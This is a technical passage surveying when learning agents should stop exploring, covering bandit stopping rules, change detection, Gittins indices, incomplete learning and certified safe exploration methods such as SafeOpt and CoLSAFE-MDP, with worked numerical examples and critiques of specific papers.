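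Even the best possible error rate for a given budget is hard to determine. Qin (2022), in *Open Problem*, explains that for two normal actions with known variances, the fixed-budget and fixed-confidence problems are equally difficult in the limit. With many actions, that equivalence can fail, and Qin lists the correct measure of difficulty as an open question. For the task of finding a good enough action, Jourdan and Réda cite Rémy Degenne's result that for every fixed-budget method, there is a problem with K normal actions on which it needs at least about K times as many trials as the fixed-confidence formula suggests. A likely reason is that an agent with a fixed budget can't run extra trials when early results mislead it.

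An agent that wants the lowest regret over an unending run should never stop exploring completely. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved this in 1985 for learners whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T, the number of rounds, on every problem in a given class. Over a long run, such a learner must try each inferior action i at least about

ln T / KL(Pᵢ, P*)

times, where Pᵢ is that action's reward distribution and P* is the best action's. For success rates of 0.5 and 0.6, this comes to about 338 trials of the worse action in a thousand rounds, 677 in a million and 1,015 in a billion.

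The logarithm appears because a permanent mistake loses more reward in a longer run. Suppose an agent stops exploring with a 5% chance of having chosen the 50% action. Over a million rounds, it would lose an expected 0.05 × 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 5,000 in reward from that chance alone, while 677 trials of the worse action would lose about 68. If the designer knows T, the agent can explore until its chance of error is about 1/T and then commit, but even this can't reach the Lai–Robbins minimum for two actions with normally distributed rewards. If the run has no end, any fixed chance of a permanent mistake makes expected regret grow in proportion to T.

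Achieving low regret can require a great deal of harm. Suppose the agent knows that the shortcut's rewards are either 1 or −200 but doesn't know how often it jams. The shortcut actually jams in 1% of uses, but it would be worth using if it jammed slightly less than once in 201 uses. The divergence between these two possibilities is about 0.002 per use, so the bound suggests that the agent will use the shortcut about 7,000 times in a million rounds and cause about 70 jams. In the original two-version example, the agent needs no such exploration, because a single jam proves that the shortcut is harmful.

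Harmless practice can replace some of this exploration. *On the Benefits of Free Exploration for Regret Minimization in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Hou, Zhong and Tan, 2026) studies an agent given some free trials that don't count towards its regret, such as tests in a simulator. If the number of free trials grows faster than ln T, the regret after deployment stays bounded however long the run. If it grows only in proportion to ln T, the agent can avoid part of the regret. An agent that knew the true means would avoid the most regret by using its free trials on the worst actions first, since trying those later adds the most regret. A designer would want the same order for safety, as long as the simulator reproduces the rewards of the real system.

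None of these aims asks whether the next trial is worth what it costs, which would give yet another time to stop.

### When the rewards change

Every stopping rule described so far depends on each action's reward distribution staying the same. When a machine wears out, a supplier changes a part, or users' preferences change, the data collected before the change describe an environment that no longer exists.

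Howard and colleagues' confidence sequences remain valid when the mean changes, but they then cover the average of the means so far. Suppose the shortcut is harmless for 10,000 uses, and then a worn part makes it harmful for the next 1,000. The interval may correctly contain the average of the means, about 0.82, even though the present mean is −1.01.

To catch such a change, the agent has to test recent results separately. The standard method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, introduced by E. S. Page in 1954. Suppose an action has long succeeded 60% of the time and the agent needs to detect a fall to 50%. It keeps a score that starts at 0 and never goes below it, adding 0.223 for each failure and subtracting 0.182 for each success. These are the log-likelihood ratios from the previous section with their signs reversed. While the success rate is 60%, the score tends to fall and stays near 0.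 If the rate drops to 50%, the score rises by about 0.02 per trial on average. If the alarm goes off when the score reaches ln 1000, or about 6.9, false alarms are at least 1,000 trials apart on average, and the agent detects the drop after about 340 trials.

Unlike a confidence sequence, this alarm will eventually go off by chance. The designer therefore chooses how often to tolerate false alarms, and making them rarer slows the response to real changes.

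After an alarm, the agent restarts by discarding its old observations of that action, and it explores again if the choice between actions may have changed. Each restart adds a new chance of error. Ten separate identifications at δ = 0.05 could have a combined error probability of up to 50%. Allowing δ/2 for the first, δ/4 for the second and so on keeps the total below δ, but makes each successive search longer.

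Some agents restart on a schedule or use only their most recent observations, which limits what they can ever prove. If an agent remembers only the last 300 uses of the shortcut, and all were clean, it can barely rule out a jam rate of 1% at 95% confidence, even if a million earlier uses were also clean.

All these methods need new observations of the action. If the agent has stopped taking an action, its existing data about that action are equally likely whether or not the action has since changed, so no test can detect a change. For example, suppose the agent gives up the shortcut after a jam and an engineer then permanently repairs the machine. Declining still gives a reward of 0 every round, so the agent sees no sign of the repair and forgoes a reward of 1 per round indefinitely.

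A learner that follows the Lai–Robbins rate never stops exploring entirely, but it would be slow to notice a change. After a million rounds, it tries the 50% action only about once every 20,000 rounds. In Hou and colleagues' example, a robot choosing between controllers can still explore a little after deployment, partly because its environment may change. Testing rejected actions at regular intervals detects changes faster, but it can cause harm. If the agent tries the shortcut once every 100 rounds, it needs 29,900 rounds after the repair to collect 299 trials without a jam. If nobody has repaired the machine, these tests cause one jam every 10,000 rounds on average.

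An agent that misses an improvement loses reward, but missing a deterioration can do far more harm, and the agent is most likely to miss one in an action that it keeps in reserve. For example, an emergency stop may have passed hundreds of tests before deployment and then gone unused for a year while its brakes rusted. The agent's interval for the emergency stop is still as narrow as it was on the day of the last test. Unless someone inspects the brakes or schedules another test, the first new observation will come in an emergency.

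## Stopping when another trial is not worth its cost

A Bayesian agent can stop exploring when the expected gain from making better choices later no longer exceeds the expected loss from another trial. This rule requires a prior, a reward for every outcome, and the number of rounds remaining, but not a chosen error rate.

### The value of information

The value of information is the expected reward of an agent's best choice after learning something, minus the expected reward of its best choice without learning it. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* cites Robert Schlaifer's 1959 work for the version measured in money. For people who dislike risk, later authors used either the increase in expected utility or the highest price they should pay for the information. The three measures agree for an agent that cares only about expected reward.

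Suppose the agent in the running example starts with even odds that the shortcut is harmless or harmful, and has 1,000 rounds. If it had to choose one action for the whole run, it would decline the shortcut and receive 0. If it knew from the start which version it faced, it would use a harmless shortcut 1,000 times and always decline a harmful one, for an expected total of 500. Knowing the version therefore raises the expected total by 500, and no amount of testing can raise it by more.

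By this measure, information that can't change a choice is worth nothing, however much the agent learns from it. Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, instead work out how an agent should act if its only aim is to gain as much information as possible about its environment. They note that the expected information from T flips of a coin with unknown bias grows without limit, like the logarithm of T. An agent with that aim always has more to learn, so it can't use the aim alone to decide when to stop.

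### The shortcut over 1,000 rounds

With even odds, the first use of the shortcut has an expected reward of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1.01) = −0.005. An agent that looked no further would decline. But it can adopt a plan: use the shortcut until the first jam, then decline for the rest of the run. A harmless shortcut then brings 1,000. A harmful one lasts about 100 uses on average before it jams, at −1.01 each, for a total of about −101. The expected total is

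0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × (−101) ≈ 450

which is only 50 less than the agent would get if it knew the truth from the start.

No other plan does better, because each clean use makes the harmless version more likely. An agent that had reason to start has no reason to quit before a jam, and a jam rules out the harmless version, so the agent only has to decide whether to start.

An agent that looks only one trial ahead badly underestimates the value of testing. Suppose it thinks the shortcut is harmful with probability 0.6, like the greedy agent in the first section that declined forever. One clean trial would lower that probability only to 0.598, so a single trial can't change the agent's choice to decline, and its value of information, taken alone, is zero. Yet the full plan has an expected total of 0.4 × 1,000 − 0.6 × 101, or about +339. Over 1,000 rounds, the plan is worth starting unless the probability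 of harm exceeds about 0.908, compared with 0.498 for an agent with one round left.

The balance shifts as jams become more costly or the run becomes shorter. These are the plan's expected totals at even odds:

| Rounds | Jam gives −200 | Jam gives −1,000 | Jam gives −2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | −38 | −86 |
| 100 | 18 | −236 | −553 |
| 1,000 | 450 | 50 | −450 |
| 10,000 | 4,950 | 4,550 | 4,050 |

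The agent should decline from the first round if the total is negative, which over 1,000 rounds happens when a jam is worse than about −1,099. A longer run favours starting because the expected loss from discovering a harmful shortcut levels off after a few hundred rounds, while the benefit of a harmless one keeps growing. If a jam is worth −200, three rounds are just enough to make the plan worthwhile.

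### The Gittins index

The shortcut is easy to analyse because the agent has only one unknown action. With several unknown actions, trying one delays trying the others, and the number of possible plans grows rapidly. In the 1970s John Gittins showed that, under certain conditions, the agent can act optimally by giving each action a score that depends only on that action and always taking the action with the highest score.

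Richard Weber explains the score as a fair charge. Weber, in *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, imagines a gambler who must pay a fixed fee every time he uses an action and may quit whenever he likes after the first use. The Gittins index is the highest fee at which he would still agree to start. As a formula, it is

G = max (expected discounted reward until quitting) / (expected discounted number of uses until quitting)

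where the maximum is over all rules for quitting. Discounting by a factor of γ per round has the same effect on the agent's plans as a chance of 1 − γ that the run ends after each round.

If the shortcut is equally likely to be harmless or harmful, the best rule is to quit after the first jam. With γ = 0.99, a harmless shortcut gives 100 discounted uses and a harmful one about 50.25. The expected discounted reward is 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 1.01 × 50.25 = 24.6, and the expected discounted number of uses is 75.1, so the index, which is their ratio, is 0.33. A gambler would pay up to 0.33 per use, even though the first use has an expected reward slightly below zero. Declining the shortcut has an index of 0, so the agent tries it. The index of the shortcut rises to 0.83 at γ = 0.999 and falls to 0.04 at γ = 0.9.

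Uncertainty about an action raises its index only as far as the agent can benefit from learning more. In Weber's table for actions that succeed or fail, with γ = 0.9 and a flat prior, an action with one success and two failures has an expected success rate of 0.40 and an index of 0.5163. An action with five successes and six failures has a higher expected success rate, 0.46, but a lower index, 0.5156. The agent should take the first action because it knows less about that action and can drop it if it does badly.

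*The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) describes the index as the sure reward that is as good as an uncertain option. Its example has three boxes. One is open and holds 10. Box 1 costs 1 to open and holds 14 or nothing with equal probability. Box 2 also costs 1 and holds 18 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. The agent may open as many boxes as it likes but keeps the contents of only one. If it could open only one more, it should choose box 1, because the expected gain over the 10, after the opening cost, is 0.5 × (14 − 10) − 1 = 1 for box 1 and 0.2 × (18 − 10) − 1 = 0.6 for box 2.

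The index of each box is the sure amount G at which opening it would just break even. For box 1, 0.5 × (14 − G) = 1 gives G = 12. For box 2, 0.2 × (18 − G) = 1 gives G = 13. The agent should open box 2 first because its index is higher, and open box 1 only if box 2 is empty. This plan is worth 11.4, compared with 11.3 for the reverse order. The agent should stop searching when the best open box holds more than the index of every closed box.

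Gittins's theorem requires that the agent use one action at a time and that its knowledge of the others not change meanwhile. The actions must also be independent, so that a trial of one reveals nothing about another. In Weber's version, the run never ends and the discount rate is constant. Scully and Terenin also allow undiscounted problems that are sure to end. They explain that when rewards are correlated, or the agent cares about something other than the expected total, the index can still be a good rule of thumb but need not be optimal. This applies to an agent with a limit on the probability of harm.

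The theorem also generally does not cover a run with a fixed number of rounds. The agent can instead work backwards from the last round, where information has no further use, and compute the best action for every possible record of successes and failures. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) shows that computers can do this for much larger two-action problems than researchers commonly believe.

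### Stopping for good on the wrong action

An agent that follows the optimal plan may never find the best action. The economist Michael Rothschild showed this in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (1974), which treats a shop's possible prices as the arms of a bandit. As Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi summarise the result in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (2010), a seller who chooses optimally from a finite set of prices may never learn the true demand. Economists call this incomplete learning.

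Suppose one action always gives 0.6 and the agent has never tried the other, which gives 1 or 0 with an unknown success rate. With a flat prior and γ = 0.9, the untried action has an index of 0.703, so the agent tries it. If the first trial fails, the index drops to 0.500 and the agent switches to the action that always gives 0.6. It never switches back because, as Weber points out, its information about the abandoned action no longer changes and the reason for switching still holds. If the true success rate is 0.8, the agent has a 20% chance of giving up the better action after one trial.

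The agent is right to stop, given its beliefs. After one failure, it expects the action to succeed a third of the time, and the index of 0.500 already includes everything it could gain from further trials. Under these beliefs, the agent will sometimes abandon a good action, but avoiding that mistake would lose more reward on average than the mistake does.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes a case called "Bayesian Agent Stops Exploring". Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives 0 before some unknown time i and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the change never happening and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to it happening at time i, which is 1/4 for time 0 and 1/12 for time 1. The discount factor is 0.9, and values are scaled so that a constant reward of 1/2 has a value of 1/2.

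An agent that never explores gets 0.5. If it tries action 1 at time 0, there is a 1/4 chance that it finds a reward of 1 and keeps it forever. Otherwise it receives 0 once and returns to action 0. The value of this plan is

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

so the agent should explore at the start.

Now suppose it tries action 1 at time 100 and receives 0. That rules out every change up to time 100 and raises the probability that the change never comes to 102/103. Any later trial then has a value of at most

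(102/103) × 0.9 × 0.5 + (1/103) × 1 ≈ 0.455

even if the agent generously assumes a reward of 1 forever in every case where a change does come. This is less than the 0.5 from staying with action 0, so the agent never tries action 1 again. If the change comes at time 150, it will go on receiving 1/2 when 1 is available.

Whether another trial is worthwhile depends heavily on the discount factor. A failed trial lowers value by 0.05 at γ = 0.9, so one last trial is worthwhile only if its chance of success is more than 1 in 11. At γ = 0.999, a chance of about 1 in 1,000 would be enough. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for an agent to stop when further exploration isn't worth the risk. They base this view on their theorem, covered later, about agents that must eventually act optimally in every environment.

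In these examples the agent gives up an action entirely, but it can also fail to learn while it keeps acting and observing. Harrison and colleagues consider a seller who knows that one of two demand curves is correct. At a price of p, a customer buys with probability 1.4 − 0.9p under the first and 0.8 − 0.3p under the second. The curves cross at a price of 1, where both give a probability of 0.5, so the seller cannot learn which curve is correct from sales at that price. A seller who assigns a probability of 2/3 to the second curve and maximises immediate revenue will charge 1 forever. Andrew McLennan showed in 1984 that even a seller who takes the value of information into account can end up at the uninformative price if future profits are discounted.

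Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II*, prove a stronger result for an agent that can choose any action within a range. The outcome is α + βx plus normal noise, where x is the action and the agent knows neither α nor β. Take a firm that gains α + βx in sales by shifting x units of advertising effort, at a cost of x²/2. If α and β are both 10, the best shift is 10, with an average profit of 60. Suppose the firm has instead become nearly sure that α is 26 and β is 8. It shifts 8 units and expects sales of 26 + 64 = 90. The true average is 10 + 80, also 90, so the results match its expectation even though its average profit is 58 rather than 60.

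The firm would have to vary x to discover its mistake. Small variations cost little but provide little information, and the firm expects to gain less from them as it becomes more certain. Kaji and colleagues prove that for every discount factor below 1, this gain eventually becomes too small to justify the variation needed to learn β. When the prior gives full probability to cases that meet their regularity conditions, an optimal agent has probability 1 of failing to learn the true β, and it knows this in advance. Outside data or forced experiments could change the conclusion.

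### The prior and the price of harm

All these calculations assume that the prior is accurate. If 95% of the shortcuts an agent meets are harmful but it starts out believing each is equally likely to be harmful or safe, it expects +450 per shortcut over 1,000 rounds and actually averages about −46. An overly pessimistic prior is harder to correct, because an agent that wrongly declines from the first round never gets evidence against its prior.

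The method also does not limit the chance of harm. At even odds, the plan worth +450 has a 50% chance of causing a jam, because a harmful shortcut is almost certain to jam within 1,000 uses. Raising the penalty can only leave this chance at 50% or cut it to zero, because the agent follows the same plan for every penalty up to about 1,099 and never tries the shortcut above that. A designer who would accept a 5% chance has to impose that limit separately.

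Nothing limits the chance of error either. If a jam is worth −2,000, the agent declines in all 1,000 rounds and has a 50% chance of being wrong. Medical researchers face a version of this problem. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (2015) compares bandit rules with fixed randomisation and finds that the bandit rules give more patients the better treatment but have severely limited statistical power, so a trial is likely to miss a real difference between treatments.

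A Bayesian can reply that guaranteeing an error rate may lose more reward than it saves by preventing errors. Suppose two actions succeed 60% and 59% of the time. By the bound given earlier, identifying the better one with at most a 5% chance of error takes at least 53,000 trials. About half of those go to the worse action, which loses about 265 successes. In a run of 1,000 rounds, an agent that always took the worse action would lose 10 successes.

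The same argument can support caution. If a jam has a reward of −2,000, the test requiring 299 clean trials would lose an expected 1,807 if the shortcut is harmful, or about 900 if it is equally likely to be harmful or harmless. Knowing for certain whether the shortcut is harmful would add only 500 to the expected reward over 1,000 rounds. The agent therefore does better to skip the test, which also avoids causing any jams.

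Jacko traces the disagreement to different schools of bandit research. Followers of Herbert Robbins prioritize finding the better action over limiting the reward lost during the search, while the Bayesian schools weigh the two according to the horizon or the discount factor. Much of the dispute over clinical trials therefore depends on which people the horizon includes. Stopping early on the treatment that looks better may be optimal if the horizon covers only the 200 patients in a trial, but by the same calculation, a longer trial is better if it also covers the 100,000 people who will later receive the chosen treatment.

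## Exploring inside a region certified as safe

A bandit agent can try any action in any round, but an agent in an MDP has to reach a state before it can learn what its actions do there, and getting there may be dangerous. To decide whether to stop exploring, it has to judge whether any unfamiliar state is still worth visiting and can be reached safely.

### Known and unknown state-action pairs

R-max (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002), the algorithm that went down cliffs it could not climb in the first section, judges what is worth visiting by treating unfamiliar actions optimistically. The agent labels every state-action pair unknown until it has tried that pair K times. It predicts the next state for known pairs from the frequencies it has observed, and pretends that every unknown pair leads to an imaginary state that gives the highest possible reward forever. It then computes the best plan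 for the next T steps in this model and follows it, replanning whenever another pair becomes known.

The agent never has to choose between exploring and exploiting. It learns something when its plan leads to an unknown pair. The plan avoids all unknown pairs only if even the highest possible reward there would not make visiting them worthwhile, and it then relies only on the accurate part of the model. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that, for any α, either the plan's average reward over T steps is within α of the best achievable, or the agent has a probability of at least α/R_max of trying an unknown pair during those steps, where R_max is the highest possible reward. If R_max is 1, a plan that falls short by more than 0.05 has at least a 1 in 20 chance of reaching an unknown pair. The number of pairs is finite and each needs only K trials, so the agent can't keep falling short forever.

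This suggests a stopping rule, although R-max doesn't include one. T has to be long enough for the best policy's average reward to settle. Designers seldom know that length, so the full algorithm tries T = 1, 2, 3 and so on indefinitely. Brafman and Tennenholtz add that in an MDP the agent can probably recognise at some point that its model is good enough, either because every pair is known or because it can show that it is unlikely to reach an unknown one. For example, if its current plan has at most a 1% chance of reaching an unknown pair, their inequality implies that its average reward is within 0.01 of the best, apart from errors in the known part of the model.

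The guarantee needs a very large K. With 10 states, T = 10, rewards between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, the formula gives 64 billion trials of each pair. A designer has to use far fewer, so the guarantee no longer applies. The original algorithm also assumes that each pair always gives the same reward, so it would record a reward of 1 for the shortcut after a single use. *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Strehl, Li and Littman, 2009) gives a version that averages the rewards instead. Even with averaging, if K is 100, a harmful shortcut has a 37% chance of entering the model as harmless.

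Strehl and colleagues measure how well such an agent learns by counting the steps on which its policy is more than ε worse than the best one. For R-max, this count is at most about

S²A / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶)

for S states and A actions, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 400 states, 5 actions, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, that is 8 × 10¹⁷. The bound also puts no limit on when the poor steps come or how bad they are. The agent could act well for a million steps and then explore again. E³, an earlier algorithm by Kearns and Singh, does have to halt in discounted problems, and it must then output a policy that is nearly optimal from the state it has reached.

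### Being able to get home

Optimism about the unknown is a poor principle for an agent that can break. Moldovan and Abbeel restrict exploration to policies that leave the agent able to return to its home state. A policy is safe at a level of 0.9 if an agent recalled at a random moment could return with probability at least 0.9, averaged over the agent's beliefs about its environment. A designer can add this condition, often called returnability, to any method that rewards the agent for visiting unfamiliar state-action pairs, including R-max.

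Staying within a list of safe states may not keep an agent safe, because safety can depend on how often the agent takes an action. If an action has a 10% chance of stranding the agent, the agent has a 90% chance of getting home after using it once, but is certain to be stranded eventually if it repeats the action forever. Averaging over the agent's beliefs about its environment can also hide danger. Suppose a door either always opens or never opens, and the agent considers the two equally likely. A planner that used the average would treat each attempt as having a 50% chance of success and calculate that repeated attempts will eventually work, even though the agent has a 50% chance of being shut in for good.

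The agent also needs to know which route to take home, because it can be certain that one exists without knowing which it is. In one of Moldovan and Abbeel's examples, the agent has two equally likely maps, and the way home goes through one place on the first map and a different place on the second.

Deciding whether any policy meets the condition is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently for every large problem. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that is easier to compute, which keeps the guarantee but rules out some safe policies. Their agent stops once no state-action pair has an exploration bonus. With R-max's bonus, the agent never stops if there is a region beyond a cliff. It is not allowed to go there, so the region stays unknown and keeps its bonus.

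### SafeOpt and its successors

A certified safe set is the set of states or actions that are safe with high probability, given the data and some assumptions. SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos, Burdick and Krause introduced in 2015, enlarges such a set step by step. It models the unknown safety of each action with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that usually give similar values to similar inputs. From a few noisy measurements, the process predicts a mean and a standard deviation for every other input. If an agent has tested a machine at speeds of 1.0 and 1.1, the prediction for 1.2 will be fairly precise, while the prediction for 3.0 will be very uncertain. SafeOpt tries an action only if the whole confidence interval for its safety lies on the safe side of the limit.

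SafeOpt is a bandit algorithm, so it can jump to any action it has certified. A robot has to travel between locations, so it can't use a safe location if every route there is dangerous. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) describes how later algorithms dealt with this. SafeMDP (2016) restricted the agent to moves that a physical system could make, and GoOSE directed exploration towards a goal, so that the agent certifies mainly what it needs on the way. SNO-MDP first explores to establish what is safe, then maximises reward within the certified set.

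All of these methods rely on Gaussian processes, whose computing time grows with the cube of the number of observations, so ten times as much data takes about a thousand times as long. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) uses a planetary rover as its motivating example, because this growth is a serious problem for a small processor. Its algorithm, CoLSAFE-MDP, replaces the Gaussian process with a local average.

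### How CoLSAFE-MDP certifies a cell

The rover moves over a finite grid, and the result of each move is known in advance with certainty. Every cell has an unknown reward and an unknown safety value. A cell is safe if its safety value is at least a threshold h, and the rover must never enter an unsafe cell. Each time it visits a cell, it takes noisy measurements of both values.

The rover needs three assumptions to hold before it can begin. It starts in a set of cells already known to be safe, since otherwise nothing would justify its first move. The noise is sub-Gaussian with a known scale σ. The reward and the safety value are both Lipschitz, changing by at most a known constant L per unit of distance.

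In this setting, danger is a fixed property of a place. A 35-degree slope is equally steep on every visit, whereas a harmful shortcut works well 99 times in 100. If a designer used the shortcut's mean reward as its safety value, with a threshold of 0, CoLSAFE-MDP would never try it. Declining is the only action known to be safe, and its value is exactly at the threshold, so there is no margin for certifying any action that differs from it.

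The rover estimates a cell's safety value by taking a weighted average of the measurements it has made within a distance λ of that cell. This is a Nadaraya–Watson estimate, and the function that sets the weights is its kernel. Murali and colleagues use a box kernel in their experiments, which weights all these measurements equally. The rover keeps running totals for each cell, and a new measurement changes only the totals of cells within λ of it, so the time per update doesn't grow with the number of measurements.

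With a box kernel and N measurements in the window, the estimate is within

β = Lλ + (σ√(1 + N)/N) × √(2 ln(2|S|√(1 + N)/δ))

of the true value, where |S| is the number of cells. With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for the reward and the safety value of every cell at all times, so the intervals form confidence sequences. The first term allows for the difference between a cell and its neighbours, and the second allows for noise.

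For 400 cells, L = 0.08, λ = 1, σ = 0.04 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives these limits on the error:

| Measurements within λ | β |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 0.142 |
| 97 | 0.100 |
| 1,000 | 0.086 |
| 10,000 | 0.082 |

More data shrinks only the noise term, so β can never fall below Lλ = 0.08. A smaller window λ lowers this limit. With λ = 0.5, the rover needs only 11 local measurements, instead of 97, to bring β down to 0.1, but each measurement then counts towards fewer cells.

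The rover keeps only the part of each new interval that overlaps the earlier ones, so its intervals never widen. It uses the lower end of each interval to certify new cells. Suppose the lower end for a certified cell is 0.2 above the threshold. Safety can fall by at most 0.08 per unit of distance, so every cell within 0.2/0.08 = 2.5 units must be safe. The rover adds such a cell to its pessimistic safe set if it can enter the cell in one step from the previous set and return through safe cells. It moves only within this set. By induction, if the starting cells are safe and all the intervals are correct, every cell it enters is safe. The probability that it ever enters an unsafe cell is therefore at most δ.

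A second, optimistic set uses the top of each interval in the same way and contains the cells that could still turn out to be safe. If the rover has no measurements near a cell, that cell's interval has no upper limit, so at first the optimistic set can include almost every cell the rover might reach. Exploration might still certify as safe the cells that are in the optimistic set but not the pessimistic one.

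### Choosing a target and stopping

The rover picks the border cell with the widest safety interval, drives there by the shortest certified route and takes a measurement. A border cell is a certified cell with a move leading to a cell that is possibly safe but uncertified. If there are no border cells, the rover picks the certified cell with the widest interval. Exploration ends when no certified cell has an interval wider than 2β̄, where β̄ is an error the designer chooses in advance. β̄ has to be larger than Lλ, or the rover might never stop.

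Exploration time is bounded because the rover can target each cell only a limited number of times. Let N now be the number of local measurements that guarantees an error of at most β̄, which is 97 in the example with β̄ = 0.1. Each visit to a target adds at least one measurement there, so after N visits that cell's interval is narrow enough and the rover does not target it again. With |S| cells, the rover chooses at most |S|N targets. If D is the largest number of steps needed to travel between any two certified cells by the shortest route, each target takes at most D steps to reach, so exploration ends within D|S|N steps.

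On an open 20 × 20 grid where the rover can move in four directions, D is 38 and the bound is 38 × 400 × 97, or about 1.5 million steps. Detours around unsafe ground would make D larger. The actual number of steps should be much lower, because each measurement also gives information about neighbouring cells and the bound does not include this effect.

The proof has a gap, however. It assumes that every target still has an interval wider than 2β̄, but the rover chooses border cells first, even when their intervals are already narrow and a wide one remains in the interior. A border cell can stay on the border indefinitely. If the ground next to it is very close to the safety threshold, the error floor of 0.08 may prevent the rover from ever certifying that ground or ruling it out. The rover could then keep returning to the border while the wide interior interval prevents the stopping rule from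 being met. Measurements taken along the way may well solve this in practice. A simple repair would be to ignore border cells whose intervals are already narrow enough, and Shinde and colleagues' algorithm applies a filter of this kind.

After exploration, the rover gives each certified cell the highest reward its interval allows and follows the best plan within the certified set, still measuring as it goes. Murali and colleagues prove that its expected discounted reward is then within

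2β̄/(1 − γ)

of the best safe policy's. With β̄ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the promised loss is at most 0.2/0.01 = 20. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can collect more than 100, so the rover might lose a fifth of the maximum. No choice of β̄ can bring the promise below 16, because β̄ must exceed 0.08. If the best safe policy averages 0.2 per step or less, the bound promises nothing, since a policy that earned no reward at all would also satisfy it.

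A second limitation is that the proof compares the rover's plan only with policies that stay inside the certified set. Suppose the best certified cell gives 0.5 per step and a safe cell that the rover failed to certify gives 1. Staying in the certified set is worth 50 and reaching the other cell is worth nearly 100, so the rover loses almost 50, even though the theorem appears to limit the loss to 20.

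### The grid and Mars experiments

Murali and colleagues compared CoLSAFE-MDP with SNO-MDP on a 20 × 20 grid with randomly generated rewards and safety values, using the values of L, λ, σ, δ and γ given above. Neither algorithm entered an unsafe cell, and both found similarly high rewards. CoLSAFE-MDP needed more iterations but less time to expand its certified set. Its computing time stayed almost constant between 50 and 300 iterations, while the Gaussian process took steadily longer.

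The second test used a terrain model of a 40 × 40 area of Mars, made from orbital images. Slopes steeper than 29 degrees counted as unsafe, which ruled out about a sixth of the area. The rewards were again random. CoLSAFE-MDP finished exploring in 0.79 seconds without a violation and learned a policy with a mean reward of 0.981. SNO-MDP took 10.73 seconds, entered one unsafe cell, and learned a policy with a mean reward of 0.567.

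Murali and colleagues report 1,979 certified states for CoLSAFE-MDP and 674 for SNO-MDP, and they conclude that CoLSAFE-MDP found nearly three times as many. These counts can't both be right for a 40 × 40 grid, which has only 1,600 cells, about 1,333 of them safe. If 674 is correct, an algorithm that certified every safe cell would find only about twice as many. It is unclear from the published figures whether the grid was larger than stated or the count included something other than distinct cells.

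SNO-MDP also used an early-stopping rule, under which the agent stops expanding the certified set once the best policy leads back into it, so its smaller set was partly intentional. On the Mars terrain, its final certified set supported a much lower reward than CoLSAFE-MDP's. But this result comes from one stretch of terrain, and Murali and colleagues had to change SNO-MDP's published settings to reproduce its earlier results.

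### Stopping when more certainty would not change the plan

CoLSAFE-MDP has to measure every certified cell to the same precision, including cells it will never visit again. SNO-MDP's early stop avoids some of this work by checking whether expansion could still affect the plan. *Goal-oriented safe active learning for predictive control using Bayesian recurrent neural networks* (Boca de Giuli, La Bella and colleagues, 2026) turns that idea into a rule with a proof.

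Their controller repeatedly plans H steps ahead and tries to keep costs low. At each step it computes two plans. The cautious one satisfies the safety limits for every output the data still allow, and its cost includes a penalty for uncertainty. The optimistic one assumes the most favourable values the data allow. While the two costs differ by more than a threshold, the controller explores, choosing safe inputs that lead to informative measurements. Once the difference is at most

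2LεH

it stops exploring and follows the cautious plan. Here L is the most that the cost of one step can change per unit of output, and ε is the uncertainty below which a measurement no longer counts as informative. Boca de Giuli and colleagues prove that, with high probability, each phase of exploration ends after a limited number of rounds. The cautious plan then costs at most 2LεH more than the best plan of a controller that knows the true parameters but must keep a small extra distance from the limits.

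They tested the method on a simulated district heating network, in which the controller set the temperature of the water leaving the plant every five minutes. The controller stopped exploring after a finite number of steps, stayed within the safety limits, and saved about as much money as one given an exact model of the system. Its task was made considerably easier because it was given a model of how the network's internal state evolved and had to learn only how that state determined the measured temperature and power. The threshold also isn't especially strict, at about 7.6 times L over a two-hour plan with the simulation's settings.

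Exploration resumes if the objective changes and the best plan now passes through conditions the controller has little information about, because the two costs then differ again. A rule that measured everything in advance wouldn't need to resume exploring, but it would have spent time on conditions that might never matter.

### When moves are random or unknown

CoLSAFE-MDP assumes that every move goes as planned. On sand or ice, a rover may slide into a neighbouring cell, so certifying only the intended cell is not enough. Shinde and colleagues study an agent that knows the probabilities of such slips but not which states are safe. The agent can make a move only if every state it might land in is safe and it can return from each of them to the earlier safe set with probability 1, without risking an unsafe state on the way.

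An agent can be certain to return even when individual moves are unreliable. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.35 and a failure leaves the agent somewhere safe from which it can try again, the chance of 20 failures in a row is about 0.0002, and it approaches zero with more attempts. To find the states from which return is certain, the algorithm keeps those with an action that might bring the agent closer to home and cannot take it out of the safe area. It then removes any state that depended on a discarded one, and repeats this until nothing changes.

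They ran 80 trials in eight simulated landscapes with very slippery ground. The robot moved as intended with probability 0.35 and slid diagonally to one side or the other the rest of the time. Their method reached the goal in every trial without a violation. A version of GoOSE that checked only the intended next state succeeded in 35% of trials and entered an unsafe state in the other 65%.

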